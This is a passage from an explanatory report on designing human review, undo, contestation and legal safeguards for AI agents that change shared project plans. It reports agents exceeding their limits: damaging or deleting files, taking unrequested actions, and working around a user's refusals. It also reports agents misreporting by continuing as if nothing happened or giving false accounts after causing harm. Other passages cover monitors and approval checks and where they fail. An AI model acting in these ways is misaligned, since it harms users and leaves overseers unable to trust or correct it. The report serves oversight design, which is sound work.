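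Training people before they meet a bad proposal might help. In Skitka's second laboratory study, the warning about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study by Kupfer and others on hiring software, in which telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, and more thorough checking led to better decisions. Emphasising their responsibility did not significantly change how much they checked.

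Learning about the work itself also seems useful. In a 2024 study by Kücking and others, also described in the review, 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with AI help. Those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice. This is a correlation, and people who seek out such training may be more careful anyway. But the result fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people mostly missed errors they needed to know the rules to catch. A session on how the company tests payments might help the lead more than a lecture on automation bias.

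According to Romeo and Conti, a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. A short introductory course could therefore raise people's confidence more than their skill, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test a course.

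Practice with known failures would help more than a warning. The lead could review 20 old proposals, some with planted flaws, and find out after each one what they had missed. The closest evidence in the review is a 2022 study by Nourani and others, in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but also underestimated what it could do. A practice set should therefore include plenty of sound proposals, so that the lead also learns to recognise good ones. No one has yet tested whether such practice improves people's judgement of shared plans.

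### Hearing the other side

One possible remedy for one-sided advice like that in the farming cooperative trial is to make agents present both sides. Bansal and colleagues tested something close to this. In one version of their experiment, the AI gave reasons for its two most likely answers. In another, it gave reasons for both only when its confidence was low.

As intended, people who saw the second version agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the counterargument may have made people suspicious without helping them find the right answer.

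A lead might do better, because they know things about the team that could settle the question. But giving both sides equal space can hide a decisive fact. If the merge drops the payment tests, listing three advantages and three disadvantages makes the case for a bad proposal look as strong as the case against it.

It may also be hard to make an agent disagree with people. The agent in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which was meant to help people reflect, challenged them in about 1% of its turns, whether or not its instructions asked it to. It did respond to changes in rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of replies. The instruction "challenge the lead's thinking" may therefore achieve less than "give one reason to leave this task with Ana", because anyone can check whether the reply includes a reason.

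An agent could instead ask for the lead's view before giving its own. This is untested for shared plans, and the evidence on answering first suggests mixed results. The lead might keep a good idea that the agent would otherwise have talked them out of, or cling to a bad one. A lead who has no opinion yet may only guess.

### Reviewing a plan with many parts

Most of these experiments asked people for one answer at a time, and confidence scores depend on that more than some other measures do. A single score works for "Is this review positive?" but is hard to interpret for the launch proposal. If the agent is 90% sure of each change (the merge, the reassignment and the new date) and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is only 73%. The lead also can't tell from one score which part to check. Separate scores would be more useful, especially for claims that the team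 can later compare with what happened, such as "Ben will finish this in two days".

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is easy when the task is to pick an ingredient, but drafting a launch plan first could take all afternoon. A lead could instead spend a minute listing what any plan must respect, for example that payments need their own tests and that Ben can't have three tasks due on one day. Checking the AI's proposal against that list could reveal a missing step. Nobody seems to have tested this version, and it would work only for requirements the lead remembers.

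Two-sided advice fits a choice between two options, but the launch proposal has three parts, and the lead could also choose another date entirely. A manageable compromise is to compare each part with making no change, though this can mislead when one part depends on another.

A fixed delay can be added before any proposal, but it doesn't direct people's attention to anything in particular. Thirty seconds is long enough to study a picture of a meal but not a board of 40 tasks. Explanations that list what would change and questions about assumptions seem better suited to plans, because they point people to particular steps and consequences.

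It may also help to decide beforehand which parts of the plan need the lead's judgement. Only three of the more than 100 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, people and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On the launch board, the agent might look for duplicate tasks and clashing dates, while the lead judges how much work Ben can take on and how long the customers will wait.

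## How can an AI's proposed change be made easier to review and undo?

A project lead could probably review the launch proposal in ten minutes if software traced its effects first. The agent would edit a draft copy of the plan instead of the live board. Software would compare the two versions, identify whom the changes affect, settle the trivial ones and send the lead only the important ones. It would then record the decision and keep the old version so the team could restore it. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, mainly with coding agents rather than team plans.

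### Showing what would change

A diff of the launch board, like the ones developers use to review code, would list a merge, a new owner and a new date. Reviewers need more than that, because some of the worst effects fall on tasks the agent didn't edit.

Software can find these by calculating the schedule from both the current plan and the draft, then listing every task whose dates or owner differ. It needs the links between tasks, an estimate of how long each one takes, and everyone's calendar. This would catch the translators' delay if Ben takes over Ana's demonstration account, provided the calculation lets him do only one task at a time. The main weakness is the estimates. If the account takes Ben four days instead of the estimated two, the screen will show a precise but wrong date.

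Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether it helps to show people consequences. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to allow 12 actions by an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had said that an auditor should receive summary totals only. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, which looked harmless, but it had earlier filled that file with raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

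| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

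Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Suppose these rates applied to 100 proposals for the launch board, ten of them flawed, and the team lost ten hours for each flawed proposal it accepted and one hour for each sound proposal it refused. The team would lose about 63 hours with the short description and about 37 with the fullest screen, which would add 28 minutes of reading. If fewer than about 2% of proposals were flawed, the extra refusals of sound ones would cancel the gain. People would probably catch a smaller share of flaws than these volunteers did, because half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe.

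The consequence screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such actions with either display. The translators' delay also results from a chain of steps, so "translation moves to next week" may be too brief. The screen should also explain that Ben sets up the account first, which delays the price list the translators need.

The main objection is that people will check the summary instead of the plan. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they did not test such a summary. They also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but also gave them false confidence. Linking each consequence to the tasks behind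 it lets a lead check the summary, but it won't make a hurried lead do so.

### Working on a draft and undoing changes

If the agent works on a draft, the lead can reject a bad change before it does harm, which can be hard or impossible to undo. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had weaknesses that could lead to this. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to put right, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so these figures don't show how often agents cause lasting damage.

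User approval often failed to prevent the harm. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes in draft until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files have changed. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden harmful side effect. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the job, but a user could still have rejected the changes. The test doesn't show whether a user would have noticed, because software stood in for the user. The projects were also tiny, with at most 41 lines of code.

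The draft copy didn't hinder routine work. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with the draft copy and 98% without it, and the user had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

A shared plan is harder to restore than a personal one because colleagues keep editing it. If the lead restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday to undo the agent's changes, everything Ana entered on Tuesday disappears too. The software should therefore reverse only the agent's changes, and ask before reversing any that somebody has since built on. A draft can also go out of date while it waits for approval, so the software should recalculate its effects before applying it and ask for approval again if they have changed.

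Undoing a change doesn't reverse what people have already done in response to it. After the new launch date appears on the board, Ben turns down other work, the translators accept another job, and Carla tells her customers. The lead can restore the old date with one click, but somebody still has to phone the customers. A date change that is easy to reverse within an hour may be very hard to reverse after a week. The software could hold back notifications until the lead approves the change, then show how long it can easily be undone, for example "until Monday at 9:00, when Ben starts".

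A lead who knows a change can be undone may also read it less carefully. By the checking rule, that is reasonable only if a mistake is easy to reverse and somebody notices it in time. The team may not notice that the payment tests are missing until launch week, when restoring the old plan won't bring back the lost testing time.

### Choosing which changes reach a person

If a project lead has to approve every spelling correction, a changed launch date may get no more attention than the spelling did. Many developers already give riskier requests more attention. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The paper recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how.

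Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen products asked users to approve individual actions, 16 let them limit where the agent could act, and 14 let them write rules in advance. They conclude that none of these methods gives strong protection for little effort. They favour letting low-risk actions through and asking users only about risky ones. In one experiment they cite, this approach stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. They found no product that worked this way in April 2026, although Claude Code's auto mode now does something similar.

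Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Nobody had requested seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve every action, and another decided only on those an automated check referred to them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

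| | Approved every action | Automated check first | Set their own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated check referred all seven unrequested actions to people for review and let through eight actions that the task needed. People who had the check read far fewer requests, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who saw every request.

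Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for participants who were asked about every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the difference may also arise because Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Most participants in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

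Sorting therefore saves time, but the remaining requests still need a good review screen. The sorting also has to consider the effects on everyone, because giving Ben a task is easy to reverse on the board but may still badly disrupt his week. Small changes can also add up. If the agent delays a task by one day ten times, each change looks trivial, but the task ends up two working weeks late. The software could track the total delay since the lead's last review and, once that total passes two days, refer the next delay to the lead.

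### Adding an automated first check

An automated check can apply fixed rules, such as "nobody has three tasks due on one day", or use a second AI model to judge whether a change fits the request. Such checks can catch far more problems than people do. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%.

Hossain and colleagues also built a check, which flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions and five of 120 harmless ones. When the check could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 runs, down from 52. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. But the check held up much more legitimate work when records of the agent's actions were incomplete.

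The main objection is that the lead will over-trust the check and stop reading proposals. Reading less is partly justified. If ten proposals in 100 are flawed and a check performs as well as this one, only about 1.2% of those it passes will be flawed. If the lead takes six minutes to read a proposal and finds 80% of flaws, reading one that passed is worthwhile only when a missed flaw would waste more than about ten hours. A flaw in most small changes would waste less than that, but a flaw in a new launch date would waste more.

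A green tick is also a poor way to report the result, since it suggests that the check covered everything. Hossain and colleagues' check returns a separate result, "unknown", when it lacks evidence, and they suggest passing these cases to a person with a note of what is missing. With a note such as "Ben's calendar has not synced since Friday", the lead would know what to ask.

Wang and colleagues correctly argue that people must stay involved because even a perfect model can't know what a user never mentioned. But the lead isn't necessarily the best person to ask. If Ben has told nobody about his holiday, the lead can't catch a change that overlooks it either.

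### Recording who decided what, and why

A useful record of the launch change would list who asked for it (Carla), who approved it (the lead), the exact edits, the effects the lead saw, and the lead's reason. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting information or logs of this kind, but 42.1% said they sometimes skimped on reading an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. Few people will read a full log every day, so it is mainly useful for working out what happened after something has gone wrong.

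The software, not the agent, should write this record. Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted in some cases of harm. In 68% of them it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account.

The record also has to distinguish the agent's actions from those of the person who used it. According to Asana's *Understanding access control, memories, integrations, and approvals for AI Teammates and Dash*, the company's agents use a person's account when they work in connected tools such as Google Calendar, so their actions appear to be that person's. If an agent moves a meeting, a colleague might think the account's owner moved it.

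Refusals are harder to record than approvals, because a "no" can mean several things. After one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The paper suggests distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if the lead won't give Ben the demonstration account, the agent might offer him half of it, so the lead needs a way to say "no more work for Ben this week".

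The same researchers also warn that people may keep approving changes because they are tired or facing deadlines, so software shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as permission to stop asking.

### Testing and rotating reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build and use agents wears down the people who oversee them. Reviewers face repeated requests and more material than they can read, while getting less practice at the work itself. As agents become more capable, reviewers become less able to step in. If developers then train agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed proposals, which would make reviews even worse.

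Parts of this argument are better supported than the whole. Bainbridge gave good reasons to expect a loss of skill, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. But Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a potential danger, not one researchers have observed. Some of the evidence they cite comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, not from people reviewing an agent's work.

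Their remedies include batching related changes into one diff, running automated checks, taking breaks, regularly working without AI, and rotating reviewers between tasks. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from a change should oversee it, which would stop Carla from approving her own earlier launch. They argue that better tools would not be enough, because no interface can fix hours of fatigue or a reviewer's lack of knowledge.

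They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses several could take a break, move to other work or get more training. The planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people miss fewer problems when problems are more common. But it takes many planted errors to judge one person. A reviewer who catches four out of five could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Even if the reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the range is still 56% to 94%, and planting 20 errors at one a week takes about five months. A company could find out sooner whether its reviewers as a group are missing too much by pooling their results.

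Mitchell and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews, and that people may start optimizing for what is measured. A lead who expects planted errors may look for those and neglect everything else. Rotation has a different drawback: a new reviewer may be fresher but won't know, for example, that payment tests always overrun. Rotation would therefore suit routine approvals better than decisions about a launch date. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from research on other kinds of work and do not test them on people who oversee agents.

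### How workplace tools ask for approval

Several makers of workplace software have adopted parts of this process. In Asana, a project management tool, an agent always needs approval to remove people from a task or project, or to delete a task it didn't create. It needs approval to assign a task only if the new owner would gain access to information they couldn't already see. This assignment rule protects confidentiality, but it doesn't prevent the agent from adding to someone's workload without approval. Ben can already see the launch board, so the agent could give him Ana's task without anybody's approval.

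GitHub Issues, which software teams use to track tasks and bugs, sorts changes by the agent's confidence. In the preview that GitHub (2026) announced in July, agents record a reason for each change and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. High-confidence changes take effect automatically and the rest wait for review, although teams can choose how much to automate. The review panel shows each waiting change with its reason and confidence, and people can accept or decline changes one at a time or all at once.

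However, an agent's confidence in a change doesn't show how much harm the change could do. An agent may be confident that Ben is the best person for a task and still overload him by assigning it. An explanation can also miss this risk. In an example from Linear (2025), which makes a similar tool, the software suggests a developer called Nan because he has handled related problems, and offers two alternatives. This shows who could do the work but not who has time for it.

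Jira, another project tool, comes closest to the draft copy. Atlassian's *Save changes made in a plan* explains that edits to a plan stay in draft until somebody with the right permissions selects which to save. That person can first review all the changes to each item, and can tick a box to notify anyone watching it. The page describes edits by people, but the same process would suit an agent. If a change gives somebody work, though, telling them shouldn't be optional.

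### A review screen for the launch plan

On a screen that combined these measures, the lead would first see who asked for the change and what has happened so far: "Carla asked for a launch one week earlier. The agent has corrected four task titles. Nothing else on the live board has changed." Three decisions would follow:

| Proposed change | Calculated effects | Undo works until |
| --- | --- | --- |
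| Merge the phone and payment tests | Drops three payment tests and keeps the other 11 tests. Saves two days of testing. Tasks that wait only for the payment tests start three days later. | Testing starts |
| Give the demonstration account to Ben instead of Ana | Ben finishes the price list on Friday, not Wednesday. The translators have nothing to translate on Thursday and Friday. | Monday at 9:00, when Ben starts |
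| Launch one week earlier | Possible only with the two days saved by the merge. | Carla tells customers |

Below the table, the screen would list what the software couldn't check: "The supplier's delivery date is ten days old. Holidays and customers' travel plans may be missing." The list might remind the lead of the customer who has already booked a flight.

Each row would have three buttons: "accept", "decline" and "ask the people affected". There would be no "accept all" button, because one click would again settle three different questions. The lead could open the list of dropped tests and see the chain from Ben's new task to the translators' empty days.

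The screen would recalculate after every choice. If the lead kept the payment tests by declining the merge, the plan would lose the two days the merge had saved, and the last row would change to "Not possible: two days short". The lead could then look for two days elsewhere or tell Carla that the launch date has to stay.

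## How can people contest a change, and what does the law require?

On that review screen, Ben gets a say only if the lead clicks "ask the people affected". If the lead clicks "accept", Ben finds out on Monday that he has Ana's task. A way to contest the change would let him object even if the lead hadn't asked him.

### What contesting adds to reviewing

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 responses to Australia's proposed AI ethics framework from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. The respondents disagreed about whether being able to contest a decision is valuable in itself or just a means to fairness and accountability. But most pictured the same process that people already use to contest human decisions. On the launch board, it would have four parts:

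- Ben gets notice of the change, and of how to object, while the team can still easily undo it.
- He gets enough of an explanation to argue with, for example that the agent expects him to finish the price list on Friday.
- Somebody who can give the task back to Ana considers his objection.
- That person replies with a decision. Ben may still lose, but he knows where he stands.

Organisations often leave out one of these parts. Lyons and colleagues describe Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those who appealed ran into difficulties. They often found no instructions for appealing, and some complained that they never got an answer.

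Publishing a decision doesn't make it contestable. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that found Canada's register of federal AI systems lets people see the systems but not contest them. If Ben could read a log of the agent's changes but not respond to them, the log would have the same fault.

An explanation isn't enough either, and it may not address whether the decision was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a decision from seeking "recourse", which means accepting the decision as correct and asking what you could change to get a different one. Ben might learn that he wouldn't have been given the task if his calendar had looked fuller, but that doesn't help him if he thinks the decision was wrong.

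Some of the Australian respondents worried that the burden of contesting a decision falls on the people it has harmed. That applies to Ben, who has to find time to object in his busiest week and may not want to argue with the lead. Respondents also suggested letting others contest a decision on someone's behalf. On the launch board, a translator could then raise the problem with the price list.

The choice of reviewer also matters. An internal review is practical because the organisation that made a decision can reverse it, but it isn't independent. In a team of nine, the obvious reviewer is the lead, who has just approved the change. The lead's review may be enough if Ben has a new fact to report, such as a holiday, but somebody else should decide if he thinks the lead routinely gives him too much work.

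Suppose the software notifies three people of every change that reviewers A and B from the earlier example approve, and each person spends two minutes reading each notice. A approves all 100 proposals, so the notices take ten hours to read, but catching half of the ten flaws saves 50 hours. B approves 77 proposals, only two of them flawed, so the notices take nearly eight hours, and catching one flaw saves ten. Notices are therefore most useful when the reviewer misses many flaws. A team with a careful reviewer could limit them to changes that give somebody work or move their dates. These figures leave out the time lost to mistaken objections.

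There is little evidence on how well any of this works inside a team. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems, and found that these challenges tended to turn into long negotiations. But it drew the cases from media coverage, lawsuits and public controversies, which leave out the disputes that colleagues settle quickly and privately. Nobody seems to have tested a process for contesting an agent's changes to a shared plan.

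### Asking why Ana didn't get the task

Ben will probably first ask "Why me?", meaning why the agent chose him and not Ana. "Because it helps us launch earlier" wouldn't answer him, since that would be true of almost any task on the board. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out in *Explainable Planning* that moving closer to the goal doesn't explain why a planner chose a particular step. People who ask why a plan includes one action often want to know why it doesn't include another.

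Researchers call this a contrastive question. Krarup and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected people's questions about plans in three small planning problems. The vast majority were contrastive, and the researchers sorted them into seven types. They then proposed a way to answer them:

1. Turn the question into a restriction. Here, Ana must set up the demonstration account.
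2. Plan again with that restriction and everything else unchanged.
3. Compare the new plan with the original.

Suppose that Ana also has a customer guide to write, which takes four days and is due on Friday. The comparison would look like this:

| | Agent's plan: Ben sets up the account | Restricted plan: Ana sets up the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account ready | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Price list ready | Friday | Wednesday |
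| Translation starts | The following Monday, if the translators are free | Thursday |
| Customer guide ready | Thursday | The following Monday, one working day late |
| Ben's work for the week | 5 days | 3 days |
| Ana's work for the week | 4 days | 6 days, one of them carried over |

Ben now has grounds to contest the agent's plan. It favors Ana's guide over the translators, and the restricted plan does the reverse. He can also ask why not write the price list first. If the agent plans again with that restriction, the account moves to Thursday and Friday, three days late, and everything else is on time. If Ana knows that nobody needs the account before the following week, this plan is better than either of the others. Krarup and colleagues note that such questions can improve a plan as well as explain it.

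The method depends on software that calculates a schedule. A language model could write a convincing comparison without recalculating the schedule, and Ben couldn't tell the difference. Even a real calculation can mislead him if the estimates of how long tasks take are wrong.

Which plan is better also depends on what the team wants. Fox and colleagues give the example of a plan that takes longer but costs less, which is preferable only if money matters more than time. The software can show that one plan delays the guide by a day and the other delays the translation, but it can't determine which delay the team should accept.

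The comparison also doesn't show why the agent picked Ben. It may have picked him because he was free, or because he had finished his last five tasks early, and the table would be the same either way. To find out, Ben needs a record of the information the agent used. The reason can also determine whether European law treats the tool as high-risk.

Finally, some objections are about the goal or about fairness. All three plans assume that the team should launch a week earlier, and Ben may think that Carla's rebooked adverts don't justify the rush. He may also object that he is always the one who picks up extra work, which can't be shown by comparing two versions of one week. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) warns that some questions may not suit contrastive explanations, and that the same question can need different answers in different contexts. If Ben asks "Why me?",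 he may be asking for dates or complaining about fairness, and only a person with authority over the goal can deal with the complaint.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. At work, these include systems intended for any of the following:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, or promotion or dismissal
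- allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

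Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person made the final decision. The employer must give the explanation, using information that the system's provider must supply. The explanation would give Ben grounds to contest the decision, but Article 86 doesn't entitle him to a new one.

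The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act so that its rules for these high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An employer could keep using an older system for years without these duties.

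The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Agent Liability EU, which predates the amendments, lists it as 2 August 2026. That date may still stand, because the right is in Article 86, outside the chapter that the EU postponed. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so an employee would probably struggle to use it before then.

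The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain when allocating tasks counts as high-risk. The Commission's reason for caring is that tasks shape careers. People who get complex or visible work may win promotion, while people who get repetitive work may not. The draft separates facts about a worker's behaviour or identity from neutral requirements of the job. Applied to the launch board, it would give roughly these answers:

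| Why the agent chose Ben | High-risk under the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| His calendar shows that he is free | No |
| He holds a certificate that the task requires | No |
| He is nearest to the customer | Generally no |
| He responds to customers fastest | Yes |
| He has the best performance rating | Yes |
| He has done similar tasks before | Hard to say |

Experience is hard to classify because it is directly relevant to the job, like a certificate, but is also a record of what Ben has done, like a rating. The guidelines are still a draft, and courts may interpret the Act differently.

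Adding an approve button doesn't necessarily take a tool out of the high-risk category. Under the draft, a system can count as making decisions about the terms of work even if a manager formally makes them, provided the manager relies significantly on its output. The draft covers only important decisions, such as refusing leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours, and excludes day-to-day matters such as allocating office space. Twelve extra hours in one busy week may or may not be covered, but a plan that moved Ben to permanent evening work clearly would be.

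### Can the law require people to be aware of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that authorities can enforce it as written.

Providers may treat the awareness requirement as a duty to display a notice. If a line at the bottom of the screen says "AI can be wrong, and you may over-rely on it", the provider has arguably made the lead aware. The evidence suggests this would achieve little. For example, Skitka's warning to students reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to show that its measures work.

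The provider has this duty but controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen, but the employer decides whether the lead reviews five proposals a day or 60. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together and hold employers responsible for the causes they control. That reading is sensible, but an employer could dispute it because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

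Proof is even harder, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad approval rarely shows what caused it. The lead might approve the merge that drops the payment tests because of automation bias, or because they don't know the bank's rules. Re-creating the decision as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records, including the times of decisions. An approval two seconds after the proposal opened would be suspicious, but one after four minutes wouldn't prove that the lead had read it.

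A court may also be unable to determine what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues, in which an AI system selects job applicants for interview. The provider requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, which breaks the rule. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably judge the selection fair. If the recruiter approves it, nobody can easily tell whether the approval reflects good judgement or automation bias.

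Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for naming only automation bias. A provider that worries about fines for over-reliance has a reason to design software that encourages people to reject too much of its advice. Rejecting good advice harms the employer and may harm the people affected by the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus may reflect a deliberate preference for human autonomy, even if that allows some human error. That preference is easier to defend for a decision to dismiss someone than for a launch plan, where needless refusals also waste colleagues' time.

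Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that support the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. They say the best approach might be to test each oversight arrangement, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

The cost of testing is a weaker objection when software has thousands of customers. Anthropic has already run a large test with a planted command, and a provider of task allocation software could run a similar one for each major version. A regulator could then ask what share of flawed proposals reviewers catch and what share of sound ones they refuse, without proving what anyone was aware of. The results wouldn't show how an exhausted lead at a particular company performs, so large employers would need to run their own tests.

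### Data protection and platform work

Data protection law provides an older right to contest. According to Lyons and colleagues, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similar effect on a person. If the article allows such a decision because the person consented or a contract requires it, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't specify how the review should work.

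A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made it less certain that having a human approver takes an employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the ruling, a decision counts as automated if the automated result was decisive for it, even if a person had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an employer could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR.

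By that reasoning, a manager who approves everything unread may not count as a human decision-maker. But that helps Ben only if the decision affects him seriously enough. Dismissing him on the agent's recommendation would surely qualify, but giving him a two-day task almost certainly wouldn't.

The EU's Platform Work Directive should give further protection to people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. According to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*, platforms must be open about how they use algorithms to manage work, and a human must make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. Human review comes closer to letting workers contest a decision than Article 86 does, because it can change the outcome.

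Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were probably late. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reported slow progress across the EU. The Czech government had published a draft law but expected its main provisions to take effect only on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported that in May Germany was still drafting its law and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so riders in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait for these protections.

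### Which team tools fall outside these rules?

Most agents that rearrange a project board probably fall outside the rules on high-risk AI, automated decisions and platform work. The launch agent falls outside them if it uses only task lengths, links between tasks and the hours people mark as free. So do agents that edit shared documents or code, as long as nobody uses them to evaluate the people whose work they edit. Even in recruitment, a more sensitive area, the Commission's draft exempts software that only finds interview times that fit everyone's calendar.

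The board would probably become high-risk if its maker added one small feature, a "best person for this task" suggestion based on how quickly people finish their work. A weekly report to managers on each person's output could have the same effect, because monitoring performance is a separate high-risk category. Under the current rules, the maker of such a tool would have to comply from December 2027.

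One AI Act duty does cover ordinary tools. Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of how to use AI. The July amendments clarified that companies needn't guarantee any employee reaches a particular level. A training session about the launch agent could meet this duty, but it would give Ben no way to object to a change.

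The law therefore leaves a gap when the harm comes from bad scheduling rather than profiling. An agent that has no data about Ben except his free hours can still badly disrupt his week, and it falls outside the high-risk rules because it has so little data about him. His contract or national labour law may protect him from excessive hours, but probably not from a badly timed task.

A team can fill much of this gap with its own rule. For example, the rule could say that an agent's change can't give anyone more than half a day of extra work until that person has had a working day to object. An objection would put the change on hold, and someone other than the person who requested the change would have to reply within another day. In the launch plan example, Carla could wait up to two days for an answer, but Ben could point out the price list problem before the translators lost a day of work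 on Thursday.
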